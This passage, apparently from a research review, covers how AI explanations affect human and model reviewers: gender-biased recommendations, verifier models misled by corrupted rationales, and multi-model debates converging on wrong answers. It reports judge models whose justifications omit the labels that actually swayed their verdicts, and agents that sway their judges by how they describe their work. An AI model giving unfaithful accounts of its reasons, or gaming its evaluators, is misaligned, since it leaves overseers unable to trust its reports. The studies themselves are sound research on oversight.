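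Everyone received the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong. The wrong ones all followed gender stereotypes. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. One group saw no explanation. A second saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". A third saw highlighted words that predict gender, such as pronouns and "husband". Both sets of highlights were faithful, because the researchers had trained two models on separate vocabularies and picked biographies where the models agreed.

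Participants who saw the gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among those who saw the job-related words. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, according to the McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Accuracy was 59.5 percent without an explanation, 56.9 percent with job-related words and 58.0 percent with gendered words, and these differences were not significant.

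The explanations changed whom the errors affected. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41.3 percent of female professors for teachers, but only 21.9 percent of male professors. Explanations with gendered words cut this gap from about 19 points to 9.7, partly because participants mistook more male professors for teachers. Explanations with job-related words widened the gap. Participants who saw them also corrected fewer of the cases where the AI had labelled a male teacher as a professor, although the AI's recommendations were the same.

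Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations showing only job-related words made people regard the AI as fairer and correct fewer of its stereotyped errors. Nobody in the experiment saw an unfaithful explanation, but an explanation that omits a reason can put a reviewer in the same position, with a biased recommendation and a reason for it that seems legitimate.

### Whether naming the driver helps

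Even a faithful explanation may not tell reviewers what they need to know. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They had trained their AI on data altered to disadvantage women. One version of the AI used the applicant's gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university as a *proxy* for gender (a feature that stands in for another) and marked down applicants from women's colleges.

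Each participant saw ten applications with the AI's predictions, which were favourable for 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. Participants were more likely to recognise that the AI was unfair when the chart included gender, but not when it included the women's college. The chart showed the feature behind the disparity in both cases, but many people didn't know or didn't consider that the college indicated an applicant's gender.

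In both cases, the charts made participants' own predictions less favourable to women. Even participants who recognised the direct bias followed it more than those who saw no chart. This seems to conflict with the result for gendered words in the biographies, and with Chan's finding that lenders overrode an AI that penalised women.

The other information on the screen may be one reason. The gendered words gave people no acceptable reason for the prediction, whereas the charts also showed the loan amount, occupation and other ordinary features. One participant accepted a prediction against a woman, reasoning that the other factors still counted against her. A rationale that lists an objectionable factor among several good reasons may therefore do little to stop a reviewer from accepting the recommendation.

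Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the AI favoured men and gave them ten more applications. In one of the college groups, they also revealed which colleges had mostly female students. Participants who had the college version became more aware of the unfairness and made more favourable predictions for women when they had both this information and the charts. Without the charts, the information raised awareness but did not significantly change decisions.

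However, people who had both the charts and the warning were no fairer in their decisions than people who had neither, so the warning mostly undid the harm from the charts. Some participants also trusted the AI regardless, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The invented bank could run into the same problem if its model's explanations started to show that informal writing counts against applicants. An officer might object, or might decide that people who write carelessly are also careless with money.

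Clinicians also struggled to use explanations that showed what had driven a model's prediction. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two cases without AI, then three with a standard AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw image explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

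According to the University of Michigan, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its explanations highlighted the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, which reveal age but not pneumonia.

| AI model | Diagnostic accuracy without explanations | Diagnostic accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

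The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only about 2.3 of them, which was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2 points). The explanations may have helped somewhat, but they are unlikely to have restored all the lost accuracy.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the explanations showed clinicians that the model relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density. But a clinician had to infer from highlighted bones that the model was responding to age. The study didn't test whether a plain sentence such as "I predicted pneumonia because the patient is over 80" would have worked better. Such a sentence would at least have made the mistake easier to recognise, although the clinician would still have had to work out the correct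 diagnosis.

### Reviewers who carry a bias onward

A reviewer can also adopt the model's bias and pass it on as a personal judgement. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, participants explained some of their decisions in writing. Without the charts, they judged universities by their own impressions, and one had never heard of Kenyon College. With the charts, some wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", or that an applicant from a mixed college had attended a good university. The researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings, so these opinions probably came from the charts. If a loan officer wrote such a comment in a file, the committee could not tell that the opinion came from the model.

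The bias can also persist after people stop using the AI. Kuhl and Bush compared participants' first 20 hiring choices with their last 20, all made without recommendations. They counted only choices between a man and a woman whose qualifications had equal total scores. Participants who had received recommendations without explanations shifted towards the gender the assistant had favoured. Those who had also received explanations shifted towards the other gender.

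The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant (*p* = .003), but it comes from only 130 participants. The other 164 lacked a suitable pair in the first 20 trials, the last 20, or both. Such pairs were evidently rare, so even the 130 probably contributed only a few choices each. The result needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

It is also unclear why explanations would reverse the effect. Kuhl and Bush suggest that people may have sensed the assistant's preference and resisted it, perhaps without realizing it. That would fit with how few reported a bias. But their choices were still skewed, now towards the gender the assistant had rejected.

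By contrast, Goyal and colleagues report that an earlier study by Wang and colleagues found that explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after they no longer had access to the model's predictions or explanations. Both studies found that a biased model can affect later decisions, but they found opposite effects when people had seen explanations. At the bank, an officer who had worked with the model for a year might treat informal applicants differently even in files that the model had never assessed. A paired-input test of the model would not detect this, because the bias would be in the officer's decisions.

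## What happens when one model reads another model's rationale

Suppose the invented bank stops relying on its loan officers to catch errors and adds a second model that checks each recommendation first. A model that checks another model's answer, rationale or both is a *verifier*. Researchers often call it a judge when it grades answers or picks the better of two. A verifier can read every application in full and doesn't get bored, so it might catch errors that officers miss.

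To test how a rationale affects a verifier's verdict, researchers give the verifier the same question, evidence and proposed answer several times and change only the rationale. If the verdict changes more than it does between identical runs, the rationale must have caused the difference.

### Swapping the rationale

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran this experiment on 400 questions that each require facts from several passages. A DeepSeek model had already written an answer and a rationale for every question, and the same model then acted as the verifier. It returned a final answer, which could differ from the proposed one, and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the evidence supported the output. It did this under five conditions:

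- no rationale
- the original rationale
- a paraphrase with the same meaning
- a version with a key fact swapped for a false one, such as a name, date or place
- a version that implied a different answer from the proposed one

The table shows the results when the verifier was prompted to check the rationale. The last three columns give the share of support judgements that differed from those made with the original rationale.

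| Question set | Right answers, no rationale | Right answers, original rationale | Changed by paraphrase | Changed by false fact | Changed by conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (200) | 51.5% | 52.0% | 4% | 41% | 42.5% |
| HotpotQA (100) | 69% | 68% | 1% | 34% | 35% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (100) | 78% | 77% | 2% | 55% | 51% |

The original rationales did not improve the verifier's accuracy. It gave 250 correct answers without them and 249 with them. It already had the evidence and a proposed answer, so a rationale could add little.

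Corrupted rationales, those with a false fact or a conflicting answer, changed 34 to 55 percent of the support judgements. Some of these changes occurred because the prompt included an instruction to check the rationale, so Zhang and Wu repeated the test with a plain prompt that covered only whether the evidence supported the answer. Corrupted rationales then changed 10 to 22 percent of judgements, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for paraphrases and 1.5 percent for running identical inputs twice. False statements in the rationale therefore affected the verifier's judgements even without an instruction to check the rationale.

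Final answers changed less often, in 2 to 15 percent of cases after a false fact and 9 to 30 percent after a conflicting answer. If a verifier at the bank read a flawed rationale, it would therefore be more likely to object to the recommendation than to propose a different one.

On MuSiQue, the hardest set, the original rationales changed some of the verifier's judgements in both directions, so the average barely moved. The verifier judged 86.5 percent of outputs supported without a rationale and 85.5 percent with one, but 14 percent of its individual judgements differed, compared with 3 percent between identical runs.

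### Right answers with bad reasons

When an answer is right but its rationale contains a false statement, the verifier should accept it if the bank needs only a decision, and reject it if the rationale will go to an officer and then into a letter. Zhang and Wu call wrongly rejecting such an answer "correct-answer penalty" and wrongly accepting it "corruption overtrust".

People checked 48 corrupted rationales, 42 of which contained a valid corruption. In 13 of these, the verifier rejected a correct answer. One of the 13 rationales falsely described Fiorello La Guardia as mayor of Chicago instead of New York. In 16 others, the verifier accepted the output despite a false statement, such as that a record company's headquarters was in New York instead of Santa Monica. The remaining 13 were not clear failures, for instance because rejection was appropriate.

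In a separate check, a person reviewed ten corrupted outputs that the verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and rejected or doubted nine. The same person agreed with 19 of 20 rejections. The researchers picked these cases to be informative, so the counts are not general error rates.

On the HotpotQA questions, Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on the answer, the rationale and the output as a whole, because a single yes or no can't show that an answer is right but its rationale is wrong.

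| Rationale | Single verdict: supported | Answer supported | Rationale agrees with evidence | Whole output supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False fact | 66% | 90% | 12% | 12% |
| Conflicting answer | 65% | 84% | 11% | 9% |

When the verifier gave a single verdict on each output, it rejected 43 correct answers that came with corrupted rationales and accepted 131 outputs with corrupted rationales. When it gave separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale, it supported 26 of the 43 answers and marked the rationale as wrong in 109 of the 131 outputs. The original prompt also included an instruction to check the rationale, so the verifier could evidently find most of the errors in those 131 rationales but accepted the outputs anyway.

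The separation is incomplete, because support for the answer still fell from 100 percent to 90 and 84 percent even though the answer and the evidence had not changed.

The effect of a rationale also depends on the verifier. On the same 100 questions, corrupted rationales changed 75 to 77 percent of a Qwen model's support judgements, 28 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's, and only 2 to 8 percent of a DeepSeek reasoning model's. The reasoning model may have judged support directly from the evidence. That would protect it from a misleading rationale, but a verifier that ignores the rationale also can't flag its flaws for the next reader.

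### False statements and missing ones

Zhang and Wu use "faithful" to mean that a rationale agrees with the evidence. They did not test whether it reports what led to the answer. Their corruptions were all false statements, which a verifier can find by comparing the rationale with the passages. At the invented bank, every statement in the rationale about the debt ratio is true, so a verifier that judged the answer and the rationale separately would approve both and miss the influence of the writing style.

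Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, come somewhat closer to testing omissions by deleting steps from reasoning. They took 450 solutions to mathematics problems in which people had marked every step as correct. In one version of each solution, a model replaced a middle step with one that didn't follow. In others, the researchers deleted 10 to 70 percent of the middle steps. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's o4-mini acted as verifiers.

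The verifiers flagged 83 to 95 percent of bad steps when they saw each one with the steps before it, but they also flagged 10 to 30 percent of sound steps. They scored solutions with missing steps much too high for completeness. Even with 70 percent of the middle steps removed, their average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1, which could see the full originals and which steps were missing, gave the same solutions an average of 2.2.

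Park and colleagues found the same weakness in human readers, who noticed contradictions far more often than deletions. When a rationale omits a factor that influenced the model's answer, the omission leaves no gap in the argument, so a verifier should find it even harder to notice than a deletion.

### Explanations that lower the bar

Verifiers also accept more wrong answers when those answers come with an explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that read both images and text. The models saw a medical image, chart or photograph with a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The same answers came with or without an explanation.

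| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Justification written afterwards | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory. Let $r_W$ and $r_R$ be the shares of wrong and right answers that a judge rejects, and let *z* convert a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

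$$d' = z(r_W) - z(r_R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(r_W) + z(r_R)\right].$$

*d'* is higher when a judge better separates right from wrong answers, and *c* is lower when the judge accepts answers more readily. For the average rates in the table, adding a justification raises *d'* only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges accepted both right and wrong answers more readily, with no clear change in their ability to tell them apart. By contrast, people who read traces in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues accepted more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.

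The content of the explanations mattered. Empty text in the form of an explanation made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter. The 41 persuasive techniques the researchers tried added nothing, on average, to the effect of an ordinary plausible explanation.

Knowing the answer didn't fully protect the judges either. On a set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93 percent of the time, they rejected 84 percent of planted wrong answers without explanations and 77 percent with persuasive explanations. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers on the main questions when they saw explanations, although Luna became more lenient on another set.

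Stronger judges can also use a reasoning trace to find mistakes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge short factual answers from Qwen3-8B, only 23.2 percent of which were correct. Qwen3-8B, judging its own answers, accepted 57.8 percent as correct without the trace and 88.0 percent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers with the trace, 18.8 percent compared with 43.0 percent without it, and its agreement with the answer key rose from 76 to 84 percent.

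That improvement depended on most answers being wrong. Seeing the trace cut the share of wrong answers Claude accepted from 29 to 8 percent, but raised the share of right answers it rejected from 9 to 44 percent. At those rates, its accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers would have fallen from 81 to 74 percent. Tu and colleagues also found that traces from the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 made every judge more likely to accept wrong answers.

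*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a hotel, can likewise sway their judges by how they describe their work, even when the recorded actions are unchanged.

### Adopting a wrong answer

In a debate between models, each one answers a question, reads what the others wrote and answers again. A persuasive rationale can make a model give up its own answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with a single reader. They told a model that it had previously given the correct answer, showed it another model's wrong answer and asked it to answer again. They presented the wrong answer in four forms, and the table shows how often the reader adopted it.

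| What the reader saw | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General reasoning that proved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate. The 500 cases came from 100 questions that the researchers chose because GPT-4o seemed prone to drop a correct answer on them after reading other models' reasoning. The "previous answer" was GPT-4o's real one in only 253 cases. Because the questions were chosen for GPT-4o's weaknesses, the lower rates for the other two models don't show that they are harder to mislead in general.

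Specific wrong reasoning raised adoption in all three models, by 17 to 31 percentage points over the answer alone. Compared with simply claiming that the answer was correct, giving reasoning that proved nothing raised adoption in GPT-4o, lowered it in DeepSeek and made little difference in Qwen. The texts differed in length, which may explain part of GPT-4o's response. Length can't explain DeepSeek's response, because adoption fell when the text first got longer and rose when the longer text addressed the question.

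Reading other models' reasoning also corrects mistakes, so Hao and colleagues tested whether it helps overall. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions, and the majority answer was correct on 76.22 percent. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again, either after reconsidering on its own or after reading the others' full reasoning. Both methods raised the majority's accuracy to 77.35 percent, but exchanging reasoning used 57 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process.

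On the questions with disagreement, individual answers were right 45.9 percent of the time after an exchange of reasoning and 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone. But majority answers were right equally often, because compared with reconsidering, the exchange turned 107 of them from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong. The test used one round of exchange among copies of a single model, which may not have been independent enough to correct each other.

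### Judges that omit their own drivers

A verifier usually gives reasons for its verdict, and those reasons can also leave out something that influenced it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two answers to everyday factual questions, or of two short stories, and briefly explain the choice. They added an invented label to each text, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)", and then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

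GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72 percent of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, and 42 percent when the labels were reversed. An "expert" label had a smaller effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 percent of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, and 44 percent when the labels were reversed. Gemini chose the first story 83 percent of the time when it was labeled as human-written and the second as model-written, and 61 percent when the labels were reversed. Each figure comes from only 100 pairs, so the smallest shifts, of 3 or 4 points, could be chance.

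None of the justifications mentioned a label, but they praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. The prompt was to explain why the chosen response was better, which invites comments on the text. But if the date made an answer better in the judge's assessment, the explanation should have included it. Otherwise, the date should not have changed the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found exceptions in two open-weight models. When judging factual answers, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46 percent of its justifications and Qwen3-235B in 57 percent, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. When judging stories, both models almost never mentioned the date, and their choices still shifted by about 30 points. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the stories, and it never mentioned the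 date.

The same two open-weight models mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 25 and 46 percent of their justifications for factual answers, yet that label barely affected their choices. A reader who relied on the justifications would have overestimated the label's influence and missed another influence that was large. If the bank's verifier also reacts to informal writing, its reasons may be no more help to the loan officer than the first model's.

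In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to judge pairs of nearly equivalent summaries, labeled with the kind of system that had supposedly written them. Even when a judge reached the same verdict with and without misleading labels, its explanation changed substantially. When the researchers corrected the labels, the judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts, but only 5 to 22 percent if they had to write down their evidence before scoring. Judges working under that requirement also declared many more ties, which may account for some of the stability. The study reports no confidence intervals.

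A judge model's rationales are also a poor guide to its mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, human annotators looked at rationales for wrong verdicts and could infer the judge's verdict from 87 percent of them, but the correct verdict from only 2 percent. A person reading these rationales would have found little reason to doubt the wrong verdicts.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that model judges could match people's verdicts while giving incorrect rationales, and that even the strongest models agreed with people's reasons less than 40 percent of the time. A rationale that differs from people's isn't necessarily unfaithful, since the judge might be accurately reporting a reason that people don't share.

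*Judging the Justification* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training that rewards only the verdict, and proposes also rewarding valid, well-supported reasons. This should improve the arguments but won't necessarily make them faithful, because a model can give a valid reason that isn't the one that led to its verdict.

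## How shared rationales affect committees and groups of models

A committee at the invented bank confirms each of the loan officer's decisions. If all five members vote to reject an applicant because they read the same one-page summary and found the same sentence about debt convincing, the file may contain little more than one independent opinion, even though it seems to contain five. The same problem arises when several models discuss a case and end up agreeing.

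### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the members judge independently. Suppose *n* members are right equally often, and let *r* be the correlation between any two members' correctness. It is 0 when one member's mistake gives no clue about the others, and 1 when all are always right or wrong together. If a single judgement has variance σ², the average of all *n* has variance

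$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

An average of independent judgements would vary this much if there were

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

of them, and this is the *effective number of independent voters*. Five members are worth 5 voters when *r* is 0, about 1.7 when it is 0.5, and 1 when it is 1. Adding members hardly helps once they are correlated. At *r* = 0.5, even a very large committee is worth no more than two independent voters.

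A shared recommendation can cause this correlation even if everyone acts sensibly. Suppose each of the five members, judging alone, is right on 70 percent of files. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.837.$$

Suppose all five members see the recommendation of a model that is right 80 percent of the time and makes its errors independently of theirs. A member who disagrees with the model does best to defer to it, because the model is right in 63 percent of such cases (0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14)). If all five defer, the committee is always unanimous and is right 80 percent of the time. This makes the committee less accurate than it was without the model, even though each member is more accurate.

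The committee could have done better with the same information. If it had followed the model unless at least four members privately disagreed, it would have been right 88.1 percent of the time. But members who have already deferred to the model don't vote on their own judgements.

Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, ran an experiment much like this example. Over 60 rounds, committee members voted simultaneously and without discussion on which of two boxes contained a prize. Each member received a private hint that was right 65 percent of the time, and in some committees everyone also saw a public hint that was right 70 percent of the time.

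| | Committees of 7 | Committees of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy if everyone follows the private hint | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| Actual accuracy with private hints only | 70.0% | 82.8% |
| Actual accuracy with the public hint as well | 73.9% | 70.0% |
| Decisions that matched the public hint | 97.8% | 100% |

The public hint made the larger committees significantly less accurate. It made no significant difference to the smaller ones, partly because members who didn't get it often voted against their own hints and so did worse than they could have.

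When the two hints conflicted, participants followed the private one only about a third of the time. The best joint strategy was to follow it more than 90 percent of the time, but they came no closer to this over the 60 rounds. Many didn't realise how much a majority vote could achieve. Of the participants who had used the 70 percent public hint, 60 percent chose to have a computer cast the votes according to that single hint rather than fifteen private ones. Even those who understood the advantage of private hints could do little, because one vote changes nothing if everyone else follows the public hint.

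Participants mostly ignored a public hint that was right only 60 percent of the time, less often than their own hints. They therefore weren't following the public hint just because everyone could see it. A good model may threaten a committee's independence more than a poor one, since committee members have better reason to defer to it.

### Cascades and shared facts

In a pipeline, people usually act in turn and see what the last person decided. This can start an *information cascade*, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in 1992. Suppose a series of reviewers, each right 70 percent of the time alone, see the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. If the first two reject an application, a third who leans towards approval is outnumbered two to one and sensibly rejects it too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, so the fourth and everyone after them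 reject it for the same reason.

If the first two reviewers disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. A cascade begins when both reviewers in a pair agree. Each pair has a 49 percent chance of agreeing on the right answer and a 9 percent chance of agreeing on the wrong one, so the cascade is right in 49 out of 58 cases, or 84.5 percent, however many reviewers follow. A majority of 101 independent reviewers, by contrast, would almost never be wrong.

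Anderson and Holt later produced cascades in laboratory experiments in which people privately drew a ball from an urn and then announced their guesses one after another. Kawamura and Vlaseros cite a 2001 experiment in which Hung and Plott found that some herding also occurred in sequential majority votes and reduced their accuracy.

In the basic theory, people see earlier decisions but not the reasons for them, so a faithful rationale could stop a cascade. If the third reviewer wrote "I leaned towards approval but followed the first two", the fourth would know to count two opinions, not three. But if the third reviewer cites only the debt ratio and omits the earlier decisions that drove the choice, the rejection looks like a fresh judgement.

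Groups are not very good at using discussion to bring out what individual members know. In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups of students chose between candidates for student-body president. Groups usually picked the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but seldom did when the researchers scattered that candidate's strengths among the members. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), which used a hiring version of the task with 138 groups of three, notes that groups discuss what everyone already knows more often than what only one member knows.

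Probability partly explains why groups discuss widely known facts more often than facts only one member knows. If each member who knows a fact has a 30 percent chance of raising it, a fact that all five members know has an 83 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of language models also have trouble with information scattered among their members.

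A rationale affects which facts a committee shares. For the applicant with a ratio of 38 percent, the model's rationale left out both the large savings and the chatty statement that tipped the recommendation. Everyone on the committee has read about the ratio, the late payment and the new job, but only a member who opened the full application knows about the savings, so the savings may never come up. A good discussion could still bring them out, but not the effect of the writing style, because nobody in the room knows about it.

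### Three models in a debate

Developers often set up debates between models in the hope that the models will correct each other's mistakes. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied how debate affects the models' independence. For each of three open-weight models, three copies of the model separately answered 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. The copies then debated each question for three rounds, in which each copy saw its own previous response and those of the other two. For comparison, the copies also reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing each other's.

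To find out when a model's new answer was determined, the researchers took responses in which the answer had changed, stopped the model after it had read the others' messages but before it wrote any reasoning, and forced it to answer immediately. If this answer matched the one it had given after reasoning, they counted the change as determined before the reasoning began.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
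|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answers already fixed, debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Changed answers already fixed, no communication | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Accuracy of the majority after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with no communication | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

About half to two-thirds of the changes in debate were therefore settled before the model wrote any of its own argument. The rates without communication measure how often this happens when a model merely reconsiders. Adding meaningless filler text before the forced answer made little difference in Qwen, the only model tested this way, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how much text comes before the answer.

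The other copies' reasoning had more influence than their bare answers. Batra and colleagues removed either the reasoning or the answers from the messages and measured how far a model's preference moved towards the answer it disagreed with. In Qwen, bare answers multiplied the odds of that answer by about 1.8, while reasoning without the final answer line multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the two effects combined in Qwen and 60 percent in Gemma. On the moral questions, its share was 66 to 70 percent in all three models. But reasoning usually makes its conclusion clear, so removing the final answer line probably didn't remove the answer completely.

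All three models also responded more to a claim that a message's author had a strong track record on similar questions than to a claim that the author was a professor. If a pipeline describes its first model as highly accurate, later models may therefore give that model's reasons more weight, whether or not the reasons are faithful.

Debate improved accuracy slightly, though Llama's gain could have been due to chance. It had a much larger effect on unanimity. When the copies started split two to one, they became unanimous more than twice as often in debate as without communication. In 73 to 83 percent of those cases, they settled on the answer that already had two votes. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama became unanimous on that answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 54 and 43 percent without communication.

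Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. On those that had an answer key and on which the copies had disagreed at first, three copies that debated were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication. Three voters are worth 3 / (1 + 2*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation in their correctness, so *r* was at least 0.9 after debate and below 0.4 without it.

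A low effective number doesn't by itself mean that debate did harm, since three copies that always moved to the right answer would also be worth one voter. But on these questions the copies often converged on a mistake. After twelve rounds of debate, they were unanimously wrong 40 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 9 to 21 percent without communication. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only about 45 questions per model. Three identical votes after a debate deserve little more weight than one.

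The effect may be greatest when nobody can check the answer. Among copies of Qwen, debate increased unanimity most on moral trade-offs (by 37 points) and public policy (by 34), for which Batra and colleagues had no answer key. Applications within the bank officers' discretion are more like these questions than exam questions. However, all the models were small and each debated only with copies of itself, so larger models or more varied groups may keep more independence.

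### What the agents' reasons leave out

When a model's answer is fixed before it writes, its argument is at least partly a justification after the fact. The other models' messages changed the answer, so a faithful explanation would mention them, but the written responses often don't. Over the twelve rounds, Qwen referred to the other copies in only about a fifth of its responses, while Llama's share rose from 39 to 60 percent. These figures include responses in which nothing changed, so they don't measure how often a model failed to mention messages that changed its answer.

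The other models then read the argument in the next round. Since they respond strongly to reasoning, an argument that played no part in one model's decision can help change another's. Hao and colleagues found with single readers that specific but wrong reasoning can make a model abandon a correct answer. In a debate, a model that switches can then write a new argument for the wrong answer, and a person who reads the transcript may mistake it for independent support.

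Between a third and a half of the changed answers were not yet settled when the model began to write, so its reasoning may well have decided them. The forced answer also shows only what the model would have answered at that moment. The model could still have changed its answer if it had detected a mistake while writing.

Agents can agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but their explanations are incompatible. One writes that the drug stimulates a receptor, another that it blocks a different receptor, and the third that it inhibits an enzyme.

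To measure such disagreement, Wang and Yang compared the written reasoning of agents that had chosen the same answer to a medical question. One program looked for contradictions between the agents' steps, and another scored how similar the steps were in meaning. After three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B debated for one round, they contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was also slightly less similar. Contradictions fell from 10.4 to 3.5 percent of matched steps on one set of about 500 questions and from 14.4 to 5.4 percent on another. Similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.787 on the first set and from 0.801 to 0.769 on the second.

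This would make sense if agents sometimes adopt an answer and then each find their own argument for it, but the experiment didn't test that. The drop in contradictions is also uncertain. After debate, no two agents gave the same answer on about 15 percent of the questions, mostly hard ones, so these were left out of the comparison. If every one of them counted as full of contradictions, debate would have more contradictions than independent voting. The lower similarity on the second set of questions is better supported, and a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B found the same pattern.

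A committee may find three different arguments for a recommendation more convincing than one argument repeated three times. But if the agents that wrote the arguments had already read each other's answers, the variety is weak evidence that they judged independently.

### When discussion between models helps

Debate works much better on some tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth, or may do either. In puzzles with four characters, the groups' majority answers were completely correct 17 percent of the time before debate and 69 percent afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3 to 36 percent.

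The experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without communicating, so some of the gain may come from working through the puzzle again one character at a time. GPT-5 also broke ties, but that can't explain why individual agents improved too, from 35 to 77 percent on the smaller puzzles. An agent can check an argument about such a puzzle against the characters' statements, much as people in the maze experiments could check whether a highlighted route crossed a wall, but it has no similar way to check a claim that an applicant seems unreliable.

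Even on these puzzles, agents rarely departed from a wrong majority. The share of agents that began a round in a wrong majority and ended it with the right answer was 34.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0 percent for GPT-5 mini, and as low as 3.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the majority was right, agents in it kept the right answer at least 97 percent of the time. Groups also did better when their first answers had no clear majority, perhaps because there was no early consensus to follow.

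Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, using ten combinations of three agents. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten, by 0.8 to 8 points. On school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy in six. The models were older and weaker than current ones, and the smaller differences could be noise. Still, the contrast between the two tasks again suggests that debate helps more when agents can check each other's work.

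### Human groups with AI advice

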